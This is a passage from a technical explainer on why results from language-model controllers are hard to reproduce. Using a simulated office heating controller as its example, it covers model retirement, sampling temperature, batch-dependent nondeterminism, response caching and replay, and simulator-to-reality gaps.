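Suppose the office's parser takes the first number in the reply. This works for months because the old model's output always begins with `{"setpoint": 21.0`. At 07:15 the new model's output is "It is 18.2 °C indoors, so I am raising the setpoint to 21 °C." The parser extracts 18.2. Since that number is between 16 and 23, it passes the range check and the software sends it to the thermostat. The setpoint in the reply was good, but the office stays cold and there is no error in the log.

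A replacement model may also reject settings in the original request. Anthropic removed three sampling settings, including temperature, from the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface, which returns an error if a request contains any of them. With earlier versions of the interface, newer Claude models already rejected values other than the default. If the office had set the temperature to zero to make the setpoints steadier, it would have to delete that setting before using the successor, and the answers might then vary more.

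Time limits can also be too short for a new model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that models that wrote a long reasoning trace before answering exceeded the time limit in its older software. A heating controller can wait a minute for an answer, but a controller for a robot or a road junction often can't.

A low score after a simple swap therefore doesn't show that the new model is worse at the task. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in their rerun of the code-summary study needed different prompts from the original. Researchers could adjust the prompt and parser and test again, but they would then be testing a new controller. A test with the old prompt shows what happens if the office changes only the model name, while a test with a revised prompt gives a fairer idea of what the new model can do. With 30 simulated days and 96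 calls a day, the two tests would take 5,760 calls. The office should run both during the notice period, while it can still run the old model on the same days for comparison.

### What open weights preserve

Whether a study needs a permanent copy of its model depends on its claim. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient for an existence proof, which shows only that some system can do a task. They recommend an open-weights model for evaluating a model or comparing it with others, because its version is fixed. A provider of closed models could offer the same stability by keeping every exact version available and giving credible assurances that none had changed, but they know of no provider that does. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but outside researchers can't use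 them in the meantime.

If the office runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer can't retire that copy, redirect requests for it or add hidden instructions. The office can also share that copy with other researchers if the licence allows.

This protection covers only the downloaded copy, because the developer can update or remove the files offered under the model's name. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they got the model, and to store a copy if they can. Researchers who use an open-weight model through somebody else's service can still lose access if the host stops offering it. Ten of the fifteen hosted models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* were gone by 17 August 2026, about ten weeks after the study's measurements ended. In Dong and colleagues' audit, 19% of mentions of open-weight models did not give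 the number of parameters, even though one family may include both an 8-billion and a 70-billion version.

Hardware, software versions and quantization can still affect the answers, but researchers who run the model themselves can at least record these details.

Cost also limits which models researchers can run. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model need 16 GB of memory, which a good desktop graphics card can hold. A 405-billion-parameter model needs 810 GB, far more than an office would normally own. Most researchers choose small models, and the median size in Dong and colleagues' audit was 8 billion parameters. A result from such a model may be easy to repeat, but readers may learn little from it about what the largest models could do.

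Rerunning a study with a different model is a new experiment, so an open-weight model can't restore a result that came from a closed one. A study can prepare for the loss of a closed model by testing an open-weight model alongside it from the start, and Dong and colleagues' reporting checklist includes a named open-weight substitute as one option. Suppose the office's hosted model saves 12% over the 30 simulated days and an open-weight model saves 9%. If the provider later retires the hosted model, other researchers can still rerun the open-weight version. Getting 9% again would be good evidence that the simulator, the prompt and the energy calculation work as described, though the 12% would still depend on the original team's records.

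## Why do repeated runs of the same model differ?

Two simulations of the same Tuesday in the office may produce different series of setpoints, even with the same model weights, prompt template and weather. Part of this variation is deliberate, because most models generate text partly at random. Rounding in the server's arithmetic also contributes.

### How a model picks each token

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variation in AI agents, explains that at each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. That token is added to the text, and the model calculates new scores for the next one.

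The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours tokens with high scores (*s*):

probability of a token = exp(*s*/*T*) / (sum of exp(*s*/*T*) over all tokens)

Suppose that in the borderline case at 16:45, with the room slightly too cool, the model has produced `{"setpoint": `. Only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next, with scores of 2.0 for "21", 1.8 for "20" and 0.5 for "19".

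| Temperature | 21 °C | 20 °C | 19 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, two calls with this prompt would give different setpoints about 59% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even a sampled answer is therefore reproducible if the weights, prompt, sampling method, generator state and numerical conditions on the server are all the same. A customer of a hosted model controls only some of these.

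The customer may be unable to set the temperature either. Newer Claude models, for example, reject any value other than the default. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, recommends that researchers treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution instead of fixed measurements.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

*LLM-Testing*, by the German technology company trendig, describes 100 calls to OpenAI's hosted GPT-4.1 mini with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. The calls returned 30 different answers.

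Rounding can make repeated runs of the same model differ. A computer stores each number to a limited precision and rounds after every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

The order of the additions can change because servers process many customers' requests together, in a batch, to make full use of their graphics processors (GPUs). Small programs called kernels carry out operations such as matrix multiplication and divide up long sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The office's 16:45 prompt might share a batch with three other requests in one run and thirty in the next. The number of other requests can change the order of the office's sums, and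 therefore the last digits of its scores, but their contents don't enter into its answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that users get varying answers mainly because the output depends on the batch, which changes with how busy the server is. Users can neither see nor control this. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel processors finish. However, repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results, and the kernels that a model normally uses also give the same output for the same batch.

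To measure the effect, the team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. When the team repeated the test with kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

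Repeated runs typically match for many tokens before they first differ. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost nothing matched after it. The office's short replies are therefore less likely to differ than long ones, especially in the setpoint, which comes before the reason. If the model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before the setpoint, small differences have many more chances to affect it.

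Runs are also more likely to differ when the decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities for four models on NVIDIA and Huawei hardware while changing the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. At 07:15 the model probably gives one setpoint a probability near 1, so rounding won't alter the choice, but at 16:45 two setpoints are almost tied and rounding could change which one is chosen. At temperatures above zero, these shifts also change the odds of drawing each token.

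Numerical differences can also occur without batching. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that one NVIDIA software component gave varying results even when the GPU was handling only one request. In one case, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead of it. Vilhuber also lists expert routing, in which a model sends each token through only some of its parts.

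A server's prefix cache can have a larger effect. It saves the intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin the same way. The model still generates a new answer each time, whereas a response cache would return a stored one. The office's prompts all start with the same instructions, so the server could reuse the calculations for that part.

Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, tested 80 episodes in which an agent used tools over several turns, sending requests one at a time with the same model, seed and settings. Turning on the prefix cache changed the agent's course of action in 36.2% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. With the cache off, none of 800 repeated episodes differed. The cached calculations were repeatable from a given cache state, but that state depends on earlier requests and isn't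 part of the request a researcher would normally save.

### Three ways to make answers repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab used in its experiment, add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They omit some of the optimizations that make ordinary kernels fast. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer them.

In LLM-42, the server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then checks them by recalculating recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size, so that the sums always follow the same order. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recalculated token, discards everything after it and continues from there.

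BlockLock keeps the shape of the calculation constant. In its main version, the server pads each prompt to a set width and keeps the same number of prompts in the batch, so changing the other prompts doesn't affect the order of the sums for the protected request. When Qi and colleagues changed the other prompts between runs, the answers were identical in only 52.59% of pairs of runs with ordinary batching, and in all of them with BlockLock.

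| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | The same answer at any batch size, for every request on the server | 24–36% fewer tokens per second in Gond and colleagues' bulk tests on SGLang; more than twice the processing time in Qi and colleagues' tests on vLLM |
| LLM-42 | The same answer for requests that the user marks as needing it | With one marked request among 11, 911 tokens per second, against 931 with no guarantee and 415 with batch-invariant kernels |
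| BlockLock, main version | The same answer when the other requests change, provided the hardware, software and batch size stay fixed | On average 5.4–6.9% more time than ordinary vLLM; 43.5% more in one PyTorch test with prompts of very uneven length |

The overheads can't be ranked fairly, because the two teams used different models, hardware and workloads, and each tested its own method. BlockLock's low overhead also comes with a narrower guarantee, which would not cover the setpoints if the office moved its model to another type of GPU. Qi and colleagues have not yet tested BlockLock on models with expert routing.

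All three methods require control of the server. The office could use them with an open-weight model on its own computer, but with a hosted model it would be limited to what the provider offers. Gond and colleagues suggest that the overhead of batch-invariant kernels may be why providers largely limit repeatable inference to debugging and verification.

Repeatable answers are useful for finding bugs and checking a published run, but they don't make a controller more dependable. A model that always returns 21 °C for a reading of 18.2 °C might return 19 °C for 18.3 °C, and repeating the 18.2 °C prompt would never reveal the jump.

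### How one different setpoint changes the day

Because each setpoint affects the readings in the next prompt, one different answer can change every later prompt that day. Even a small chance of divergence at each step adds up. Suppose two runs of the same simulated day start from the same state, and that as long as they have matched so far, there is a 1% chance that their next setpoints differ. The chance that they match throughout is:

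- one day, 96 steps: 0.99^96 ≈ 0.38, or 38%
- one week, 672 steps: 0.99^672 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If the day starts at midnight, about half of all pairs will have diverged by the 17:00 call.

The 1% is an assumption, but it has some support. Qi and colleagues cite a test of 188 requests in which a model chose a function and its inputs, much as a controller chooses an action. Changing the batch altered the chosen call for two requests, or 1.1%. The task was different, though, and the test counted requests whose call changed at all, not the chance that two given runs would differ. A temperature above zero could make the rate far higher.

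The calculation also assumes that the simulator is deterministic and that the risk of divergence is the same at every step and for every pair of runs. A real controller's risk would be concentrated in borderline moments, but this changes the result little. If six steps had a 16% risk each and the other 90 had none, the average would still be 1% and the chance of two runs matching all day would be 35%. Differences between pairs have a larger effect. If half of all pairs ran under server conditions that never caused a divergence, and the other half had a 2% risk at each step, 57% of pairs would match all day.

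Two days may differ slightly and still be almost the same in every way that matters for the office. Suppose one different setpoint leaves one simulated room 0.4 °C warmer than the other, and both then receive the same heating. The warmer room loses heat faster, so the gap shrinks. Engineers call such dynamics stable. If the gap shrinks by 10% every 15 minutes, it will be 0.4 × 0.9^16 ≈ 0.07 °C after four hours. The prompt gives temperatures to one decimal place, so the two runs will soon produce mostly identical prompts again.

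This recovery depends on what the prompt contains. The office's prompt has only the latest readings and setpoint, so it no longer reflects an old difference once the rooms have converged. The prompt for the simulated robot arms in Zhang and colleagues' study kept all earlier text from the episode, so the prompts in two runs could differ even when the arms were back in the same position.

Unlike stable dynamics, thresholds can amplify small differences between runs. Suppose the office has a backup electric heater that starts when the room is at least 2 °C below the setpoint and then runs for half an hour. If the gap is 1.9 °C in one run and 2.0 °C in the other, the heater starts only in the second. Thresholds are also common in robotics, where a few millimetres can determine whether a gripper holds a cup or knocks it over.

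Runs can also differ without changing the average. In a single-turn version of Patodiya's test, the prefix cache changed the outcome of individual tasks but not the overall accuracy. A controller's energy saving over many days may likewise be steady even though no two runs of the same day match, but only repeated runs can show whether it is.

### Repeating runs over the model and the environment

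The environment varies as well as the model. On a real Wednesday, the weather, the number of staff and the open windows will differ from Tuesday's, whatever the model settings. A simulator can hold all of this fixed by using the same weather file and the same seed for the staff's movements. If the office then repeats a simulated day with new live model calls, any differences come from the model and its serving configuration. Each repeat needs its own calls because runs that share stored answers are not independent.

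To cover both kinds of variation, the office can simulate *D* different days and run each one *R* times. Let *E* be the standard deviation of the energy saving from day to day, and *M* the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same day. Then the average saving has this standard error:

standard error = √(*E*²/*D* + *M*²/(*D* × *R*))

Suppose *E* is 6 percentage points and *M* is 2.

| Different days | Runs of each day | Total runs | Standard error |
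|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 1.9 points |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 1.2 points |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 1.1 points |

Running one day 30 times is the worst choice and the most misleading. The standard error calculated from the spread of those 30 results alone would be 0.4 points, which covers only the uncertainty for that day and leaves out the other days of the winter.

With a fixed budget, more days are better than more repeats. The second run of each day barely improves the average, but without it the office can't tell how much of the variation comes from the model. To estimate *M*, the office takes the difference between the two runs on each day, squares it, averages the squares over the 30 days, halves the result and takes the square root. It can also use the pairs to check whether the model varies more on mild days, when more of its decisions are borderline. The formula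 assumes that the days are independent, so they should come from different parts of several winters rather than one cold month. The two runs of each day should be far enough apart to sample different server loads, but close enough together that the provider is unlikely to have changed the model version in between.

The simulated humanoid test ran GPT-6.2 Astra through 100 episodes, each in a new scene. The test therefore sampled a good range of scenes, but its results can't show how often the model would succeed in a scene and then fail when it tried the same scene again.

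Comparisons between two controllers should use the same simulated days for both. Arnob (2026) reports in *LLM regression testing*, a company blog post, that one model's accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0% when it answered the same 150 mathematics problems ten times at a temperature of 0.7. In 22% of the pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least three points, which an engineer might have mistaken for a real change. A paired test, which compares results problem by problem, flagged none of these pairs. The office can also use a paired test by running the fixed timetable and the language-model controller on the same 30 simulated days and analysing the daily differences.

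Nobody can rerun the same day in a live deployment, so the two kinds of variation are mixed together. The office can still measure the model's part by sending each prompt twice and acting only on the first answer, which doubles the number of calls. If the second setpoint differs from the first in 3% of cases, the estimated risk of divergence at each step is 3%. This test doesn't show how the second setpoint would have affected the room.

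### A ranking that held only at the bottom

Variation between runs can also undermine a ranking of models. In September 2026, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reported Dipankar Sarkar's audit of his own ranking. Eight open-weight models, all on one commercial service, had to list the rules and conditions in each prompt. The models processed each prompt two to five times, with response caching off. They mostly just had to copy labels already marked in the prompt.

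Sarkar measured agreement between two identical calls as the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. If one call lists A, B, C and D and the next lists B, C, D and E, the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Average agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 across the models. In 92 of the 127 combinations of model and prompt, at least two of the lists differed.

He then tested the ranking thousands of times, each time drawing a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and ranking the models again. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of draws, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. The middle four kept their places in only 27% to 48% of draws, and the top two each kept theirs in 68%. The first-placed model had results for just three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up. The ranking therefore identified the least consistent model but not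 the most consistent one.

Sarkar had measured some combinations more than once, so the ranking also depended partly on which measurement was used. Two reasonable rules for choosing between the duplicates gave different figures for four of the eight models and changed the rank of three.

Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer. Mistral's large model was slightly more consistent than its small one (0.80 against 0.77), but it found only 84% of the marked labels, while the small one found 94%. A heating controller that returned 16 °C for every prompt would be perfectly consistent, but the office would be too cold for the staff.

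The task did not involve control, and no answer affected a later prompt, so an agreement of 0.39 can't be used to calculate how often two heating runs would diverge. The least consistent model on this task might also be consistent when choosing setpoints. The resampling method can still be used to compare controllers. An office comparing several models could draw 30 days at random from its 30 simulated days, with repeats allowed, and recalculate each model's average saving. It could repeat this several thousand times and count how often the model that ranked first on the original 30 days still does.

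## What do cached responses preserve, and what do they hide?

The office's 30 simulated days produce 2,880 model answers. If the team saves them in a response cache, anyone with a copy can rerun the simulation without paying for model calls, even after the provider has retired the model. But the cache holds only the setpoints the model happened to choose in the situations that came up.

A response cache is easy to confuse with the prefix cache on a provider's server, which OpenAI calls a prompt cache. With a prefix cache, the model still generates every answer anew. For GPT-5.6 and later models, prefix caching requires at least 1,024 tokens, so the office's prompt, at roughly 100 tokens, is too short. If a study mentions "caching" without specifying the kind, readers can't tell whether the model made each decision anew.

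### Building the key

The software handles each request in three steps:

1. It builds a key from the full prompt, the model identifier and the settings.
2. It looks for that key in the store. If it finds a match (a hit), it returns the stored answer and sends nothing to the provider.
3. If it finds no match (a miss), it calls the model and saves the new answer, stops with an error, or substitutes something else.

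The key is usually a hash, a short code calculated from the request. NVIDIA's evaluation software sorts the request's fields alphabetically, so their original order doesn't matter, then calculates a SHA-256 hash. Changing one character of the request gives an unrelated hash and therefore a miss.

The key should include everything that can affect the answer. In Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, the key contains the model's name and network address, the whole message history, the generation settings, the available tools and the repetition number (UK AISI, *Caching*). *Ask WhAI* (2025), a study of how simulated agents form beliefs, leaves timestamps out of its key because they don't affect its agents' behaviour. The office's key can likewise leave out the time the request was sent, but it has to include the "Tuesday, 07:15" in the prompt, because the model uses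 it to choose the setpoint.

If the key leaves out something that matters, the lookup can return the answer to a different request, with no error message.

| Missing from the key | What could happen in the office's study |
|---|---|
| Model name | The second model in a comparison gets the first model's setpoints, and both save exactly 12% |
| Prompt wording | The team rewrites the instructions, but the setpoints stay the same |
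| Temperature | Runs at temperature 1 reuse answers from runs at temperature 0 |
| Number of the repetition | Every repeat of a day is identical, as if the model never varied |

Some real software uses keys with this little information. In lmms-eval, a program for testing models, the key consists of the task's name and the item's number, according to its *Response Cache* documentation. A researcher who rewrote a prompt but kept the task name could get the answers to the old prompt. The program stores different models' responses in separate files, but it tells the models apart only by a "best-effort" label. NVIDIA's example of a request contains the messages, the temperature and a length limit, but no model name. If real requests had only those fields, a cache folder shared by two models could return one model's answers to requests meant for the other.

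Even a complete cache key stays the same when a provider points an alias to a new model version, so UK AISI recommends using a dated name such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. Inspect caches responses for a week by default. If the provider moved the alias during that week, repeated prompts would get cached responses from the old version, while new prompts would get responses from the new one. The energy saving would then come from an unintended mixture of the two versions.

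### What a replay shows

If another team replays the 30 days and gets the 12% saving again, this shows that the recorded answers, passed through the published parser, simulator and energy calculation, lead to the reported result. A replay would also expose a missing file, an arithmetic mistake or an undisclosed manual correction. It doesn't show that the model would give those answers again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment and doesn't guarantee an exact replay of remote calls.

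Even the narrower guarantee has conditions. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four:

- the task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed;
- the surrounding software is deterministic once it receives the recorded inputs;
- the record contains every model response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state;
- the replay checks a request's content and its position in the run before it returns a stored result.

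The record therefore has to include failed calls. Promptfoo, another testing tool, doesn't cache error responses, so a later run can retry the call, which is sensible during development. But if a call failed at 09:00 and the office kept its old setpoint, a rerun from such a cache would query the model at 09:00, and the rest of the day could change. A replay also removes the delay before each answer, which may matter for faster controllers.

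Cheng (2026), in *CALM*, replayed a simulation of travellers in New York City. In three versions, GPT-4o-mini proposed each traveller's activities and options, and a statistical model then chose the departure time, means of transport and route. Each version covered 75 travellers on four days, or 900 traveller-days across the three versions. Cheng reran all 900 from 614 stored pairs of prompts and answers, without calling GPT-4o-mini again.

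The replay repeats everything that happens after the model's answer: the feasibility checks, the travel choices and the simulated network. In the study, the rate at which travellers switched their choices fell from 47.1% to 36.9% when the model was given a memory of earlier days. Others can check that calculation with the stored pairs. The pairs can't show whether new answers from GPT-4o-mini would produce a similar drop, and the study doesn't specify a dated version of the model to use for that test.

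The cache holds 614 unique pairs for the 907 model calls that the three versions logged, which implies that about a third of the calls reused an answer. The 900 traveller-days therefore contain fewer than 900 independent samples of the model's behaviour.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for finding the step that caused an agent's failure. The tool has the model decide that step again and continue from there. Because hosted models' responses vary, it reports an action-match rate instead of treating runs as reproducible. Shah gives no rate for hosted models, but reports that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replays exactly. The office could calculate its own rate by sending Tuesday's 96 recorded prompts to the model again, as long as the original model is still available.

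### When the simulator or controller changes

Cached responses are useful for testing code as long as the prompts stay the same. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe "cut-point replay", which reuses some recorded steps of a run and executes the others live with new code. They tried it on six recorded failures, using simulated model calls. In all six, the test failed on faulty code and passed on code with a safeguard.

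The office could test a repaired parser this way, using the stored reply from which the old parser took the indoor reading, 18.2, instead of the setpoint. The repaired parser should extract 21. But a thermostat set to 21 °C heats the room more than one set to 18.2 °C, so the 07:30 prompt will contain a reading that never occurred in the original run, and the cache will have no stored reply to that prompt.

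A change to the simulator has the same effect. If the team adds the windows that staff open when they feel warm, the simulated room cools a little faster and the prompts no longer match the cached ones. A change to the prompt template causes a miss at the first step.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how soon a recorded run becomes unusable after a change of model. Two small Qwen models worked on software bugs, with the temperature at zero. Gonuguntla stopped the recorded runs 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment at that point and let either the same model or the other one continue. After an early change of model, the first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases. On average, the new run matched only the first 3–8% of the remaining recorded actions before it differed. When the same model continued from the early point, the first action differed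 in 35% of cases for one model and 6% for the other.

Gonuguntla also tested a shortcut that uses the second model's own complete recorded run to predict the result of switching to that model mid-run. In five cases either the prediction or the real outcome was a success, and the shortcut was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. There were only five such cases, and the models solved at most 3% of the bugs on their own, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large these errors usually are. The errors may be smaller for a heated room than for a code repair, because the room's temperature tends to return to its earlier path. However, an exact-match cache misses as soon as a reading differs by 0.1 °C.

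### Filling the gaps

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that stored responses aren't enough if an agent makes a request that isn't among them, so the experiment needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system with two such rules. In strict mode, the software compares the rerun with the record event by event and reports an error at the first difference. In permissive mode, it makes new model calls for requests that don't match.

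Strict mode is suitable for checking a published result, because rerunning an unchanged experiment should produce no cache misses. Permissive mode is suitable for development, but a rerun then mixes stored answers with new ones, which may come from a later version of the model.

Some caches instead return the stored answer to the most similar prompt. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) notes that this allows more reuse but risks wrong answers, which could be dangerous if an agent's actions are irreversible. Similar wording is a poor basis for reusing the heating controller's answers, because prompts for 07:15, when staff are about to arrive, and 17:45, when they are about to leave, may differ by only a few characters. The paper's proposed system stores a program that writes a new answer for each prompt, so in the office that program would choose the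 setpoints.

Two larger projects have measured what happens after a cache miss. Both store tool responses, such as search results and timetable lookups, while the model under test runs live. The equivalent in the office would be to store the weather forecasts and call the model for every setpoint.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, replaced live online tools with a simulator built from recorded calls. They counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls from a small model at various stages of training:

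| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Exact match, so the software returned the stored output | 33.1% |
| A language model judged the call equivalent to a stored one and returned that output | 18.4% |
| A language model wrote a new response based on similar stored outputs | 13.8% |
| A language model rejected the call, and the agent received an error | 34.7% |

Only about half of the calls therefore received a real recorded output. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent gets an error if it takes a valid path that was not recorded. They argue that mostly mistaken calls receive these errors, because 66.8% of the calls in failed attempts were far from anything in the store. That figure is hard to interpret, since an error can itself make an attempt fail.

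*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stored 253,533 responses from ten travel tools. When a call is not in the cache, the software finds the eight most similar stored calls, and a language model writes a plausible response from them. These invented responses are logged but kept out of the main cache. Cache hit rates for the four tested models ranged from 37.7% to 66.8%, so the model with the lowest rate received mostly invented responses. Scores still barely changed with live tools. The measure of how well a plan satisfied the group, which was between about 7 and 10.5, moved by at most 0.07.

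This is good evidence that invented tool responses can leave average scores intact, at least for travel planning, but it doesn't support inventing the controller's own decisions. Filling each gap with the nearest stored setpoint would test a lookup table made from the model's past answers, and filling the gaps with a second model would test a two-model controller. Either might heat the office well, but the saving would be evidence about the new controller. With 60 substitutes among a day's 96 setpoints, the original model would have chosen fewer than half.

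### Ten runs that share one draw

Reusing answers can also make a result look more certain than it is. The system in *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately reuses one model run for periodic jobs, such as looking up the weather and logging it. A model works out the steps once, and ordinary software then repeats them with current values. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of choosing the right steps. Ten new attempts would all be right 35% of the time, while ten replays of one recording would all be right 90% of the time. The average success rate is 90% in both cases, because the replays also have a 10% chance of being wrong all ten times. Ten successful replays therefore count as only one observation of the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first run becomes permanent.

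The same problem affects the office's energy saving. Suppose the team simulates ten runs in different weather, and the saving in each run follows an additive model:

saving in run *i* = *μ* + *wᵢ* + *mᵢ*

Here *μ* is the true average saving, *wᵢ* is the effect of the weather and *mᵢ* is the effect of the model's draw (the particular answers it happened to give). The two effects are independent and average zero, with standard deviations of 4 percentage points for the weather and 3 for the draw. If all ten runs share one draw, *mᵢ* is the same in each.

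| | Calculation | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw in every run | √(4²/10 + 3²/10) | 1.6 points |
| One shared draw, true error | √(4²/10 + 3²) | 3.3 points |
| One shared draw, error suggested by the spread between runs | √(4²/10) | 1.3 points |

Averaging ten runs reduces the effect of the weather, because warm and cold spells partly cancel out, but it can't reduce the effect of a draw that is the same in every run. The shared draw moves all ten results by the same amount, so it doesn't add to the spread between them. The team would see a narrower spread than with fresh draws, even though its average was only about half as precise.

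If the average saving were 12%, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the spread would be about 9.5% to 14.5%, but the correct interval would be about 5.6% to 18.4%. If the effects are normally distributed, intervals as narrow as the first would contain the true average only about 55% of the time. Simulating more weather makes the mismatch worse. With 100 runs on the same draw, the apparent error falls to 0.4 points, but the true error is still 3.0 points.

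The additive model assumes that a given draw changes the saving by the same number of points in all weather, but a tendency to start heating early might reduce the saving more on cold days. Part of the draw's effect would then show up in the spread between runs, and the apparent error would be less misleading.

An ordinary exact-match cache wouldn't usually cause this problem, because different weather produces different readings and therefore new model calls. All ten runs would share a draw if:

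- the office applied one recorded day's setpoints in ten kinds of weather;
- the model wrote one heating rule, which ordinary code then applied in every run;
- the key contained only the step number, so that each run's 07:15 request got the first run's answer.

Rounding the readings before the lookup would mean that some answers are shared, and the true error would be somewhere in between. If the same simulated day were repeated ten times with one stored answer per prompt, the weather would also be the same, so all ten results would be identical and the apparent error would be zero. Shah avoids caching in one part of *Causal Agent Replay* because it would similarly remove the variance and "report false confidence".

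The remedy is to store several answers to the same prompt, as in Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025), *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*. Their cache keeps the answers in sequence, and the programmer specifies whether a step should repeat an earlier answer or take the next unused one. The team tested this on a tool that rewrites ambiguous programming problems. The original run on 100 problems cost $1.10 and took about 29 minutes of model time. A replay cost nothing and gave byte-for-byte identical results. When the team doubled the number of sample programs per problem, reusing the stored answers cut the cost from $1.68 to $0.84.

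Inspect and Promptfoo offer a simpler version by keeping a separate set of stored answers for each repetition. If the cache key includes the run number, ten one-day runs in the office would need 960 model calls. A later replay would reproduce all ten results and the spread among them.

If the model writes a heating rule instead of choosing each setpoint, the office could ask for five independent rules and test each in two kinds of weather. The standard error would be √(4²/10 + 3²/5) ≈ 1.8 points, close to the 1.6 points for ten fresh draws. The team should calculate this error from the five rules' averages, because two runs with the same rule are not independent.

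## What does a simulator leave out?

Even with fresh model calls for every simulated day, the office's 12% saving comes from a simulated building. The real building will differ from the simulated one, and the hosted model can fail in ways that never come up in the simulator.

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated a junction in Kuwait using real hourly traffic counts. A learned controller reduced the average delay by 46% compared with fixed-time signals. Alsaqabi obtained this result with perfect communication between devices, leaving slow and lost messages to future work.

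In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse such controllers do when one part of their environment changes. They divided the possible changes into four kinds: observations, actions, transitions and rewards.

### Four ways a real junction can differ

**Observations** are the sensors' readings of the true state. If a detector covers only the last 20 metres before the stop line, a queue of fifteen cars may look like a queue of three. In the office, a temperature sensor above a radiator might read 21 °C while the desks are at 19 °C. Sensors also break. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% produced no data.

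**Actions** can differ because the equipment may not carry out the controller's request, or may carry it out late. Many real traffic signals run a countdown before they change, and rules such as minimum green times forbid some switches. An office boiler may have a safety timer that prevents it from restarting for ten minutes.

**Transitions** are the way one state leads to the next. In snow, cars pull away slowly, so fewer get through on each green light. The benchmark's snow setting lowers their acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared. The office's simulator would get transitions wrong if it left out the windows that staff open.

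**Rewards** define what a simulator counts as success. A traffic simulator may score only queues and delays, while the city also cares about exhaust fumes and near-collisions. If the office's simulator counts only the heating system's energy, it will overstate the saving if cold staff bring in their own electric heaters.

Even a reward that includes the right goals can measure them badly. Al Rafi and colleagues first measured fairness by comparing how many vehicles got through from each approach road. Total gridlock scored well, because no road got more vehicles through than any other. They corrected this by adding a penalty for waiting.

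### A second simulator in place of the real world

The team trained its controllers in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and tested them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. This let the team change one thing at a time, which is impossible at a real junction. Live measurements are still needed to find out how well simulations predict real results.

Before adding any differences, the team matched the two simulators until a controller's average travel time differed by at most about 19 seconds between them. It then tested 33 altered settings on ten road networks in the United States, Germany and China, each with one to 16 signals. With 18 remedies and two main controllers, this came to 3,760 runs.

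None of the controllers used a language model. The two main ones, DQN and PressLight, learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. Two simpler controllers, a fixed timetable and a rule based on queue lengths, were included for comparison. The results show how much the four differences can matter at a junction, but the differences might affect a language model more or less than they affected these controllers.

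### Large gaps and effective remedies

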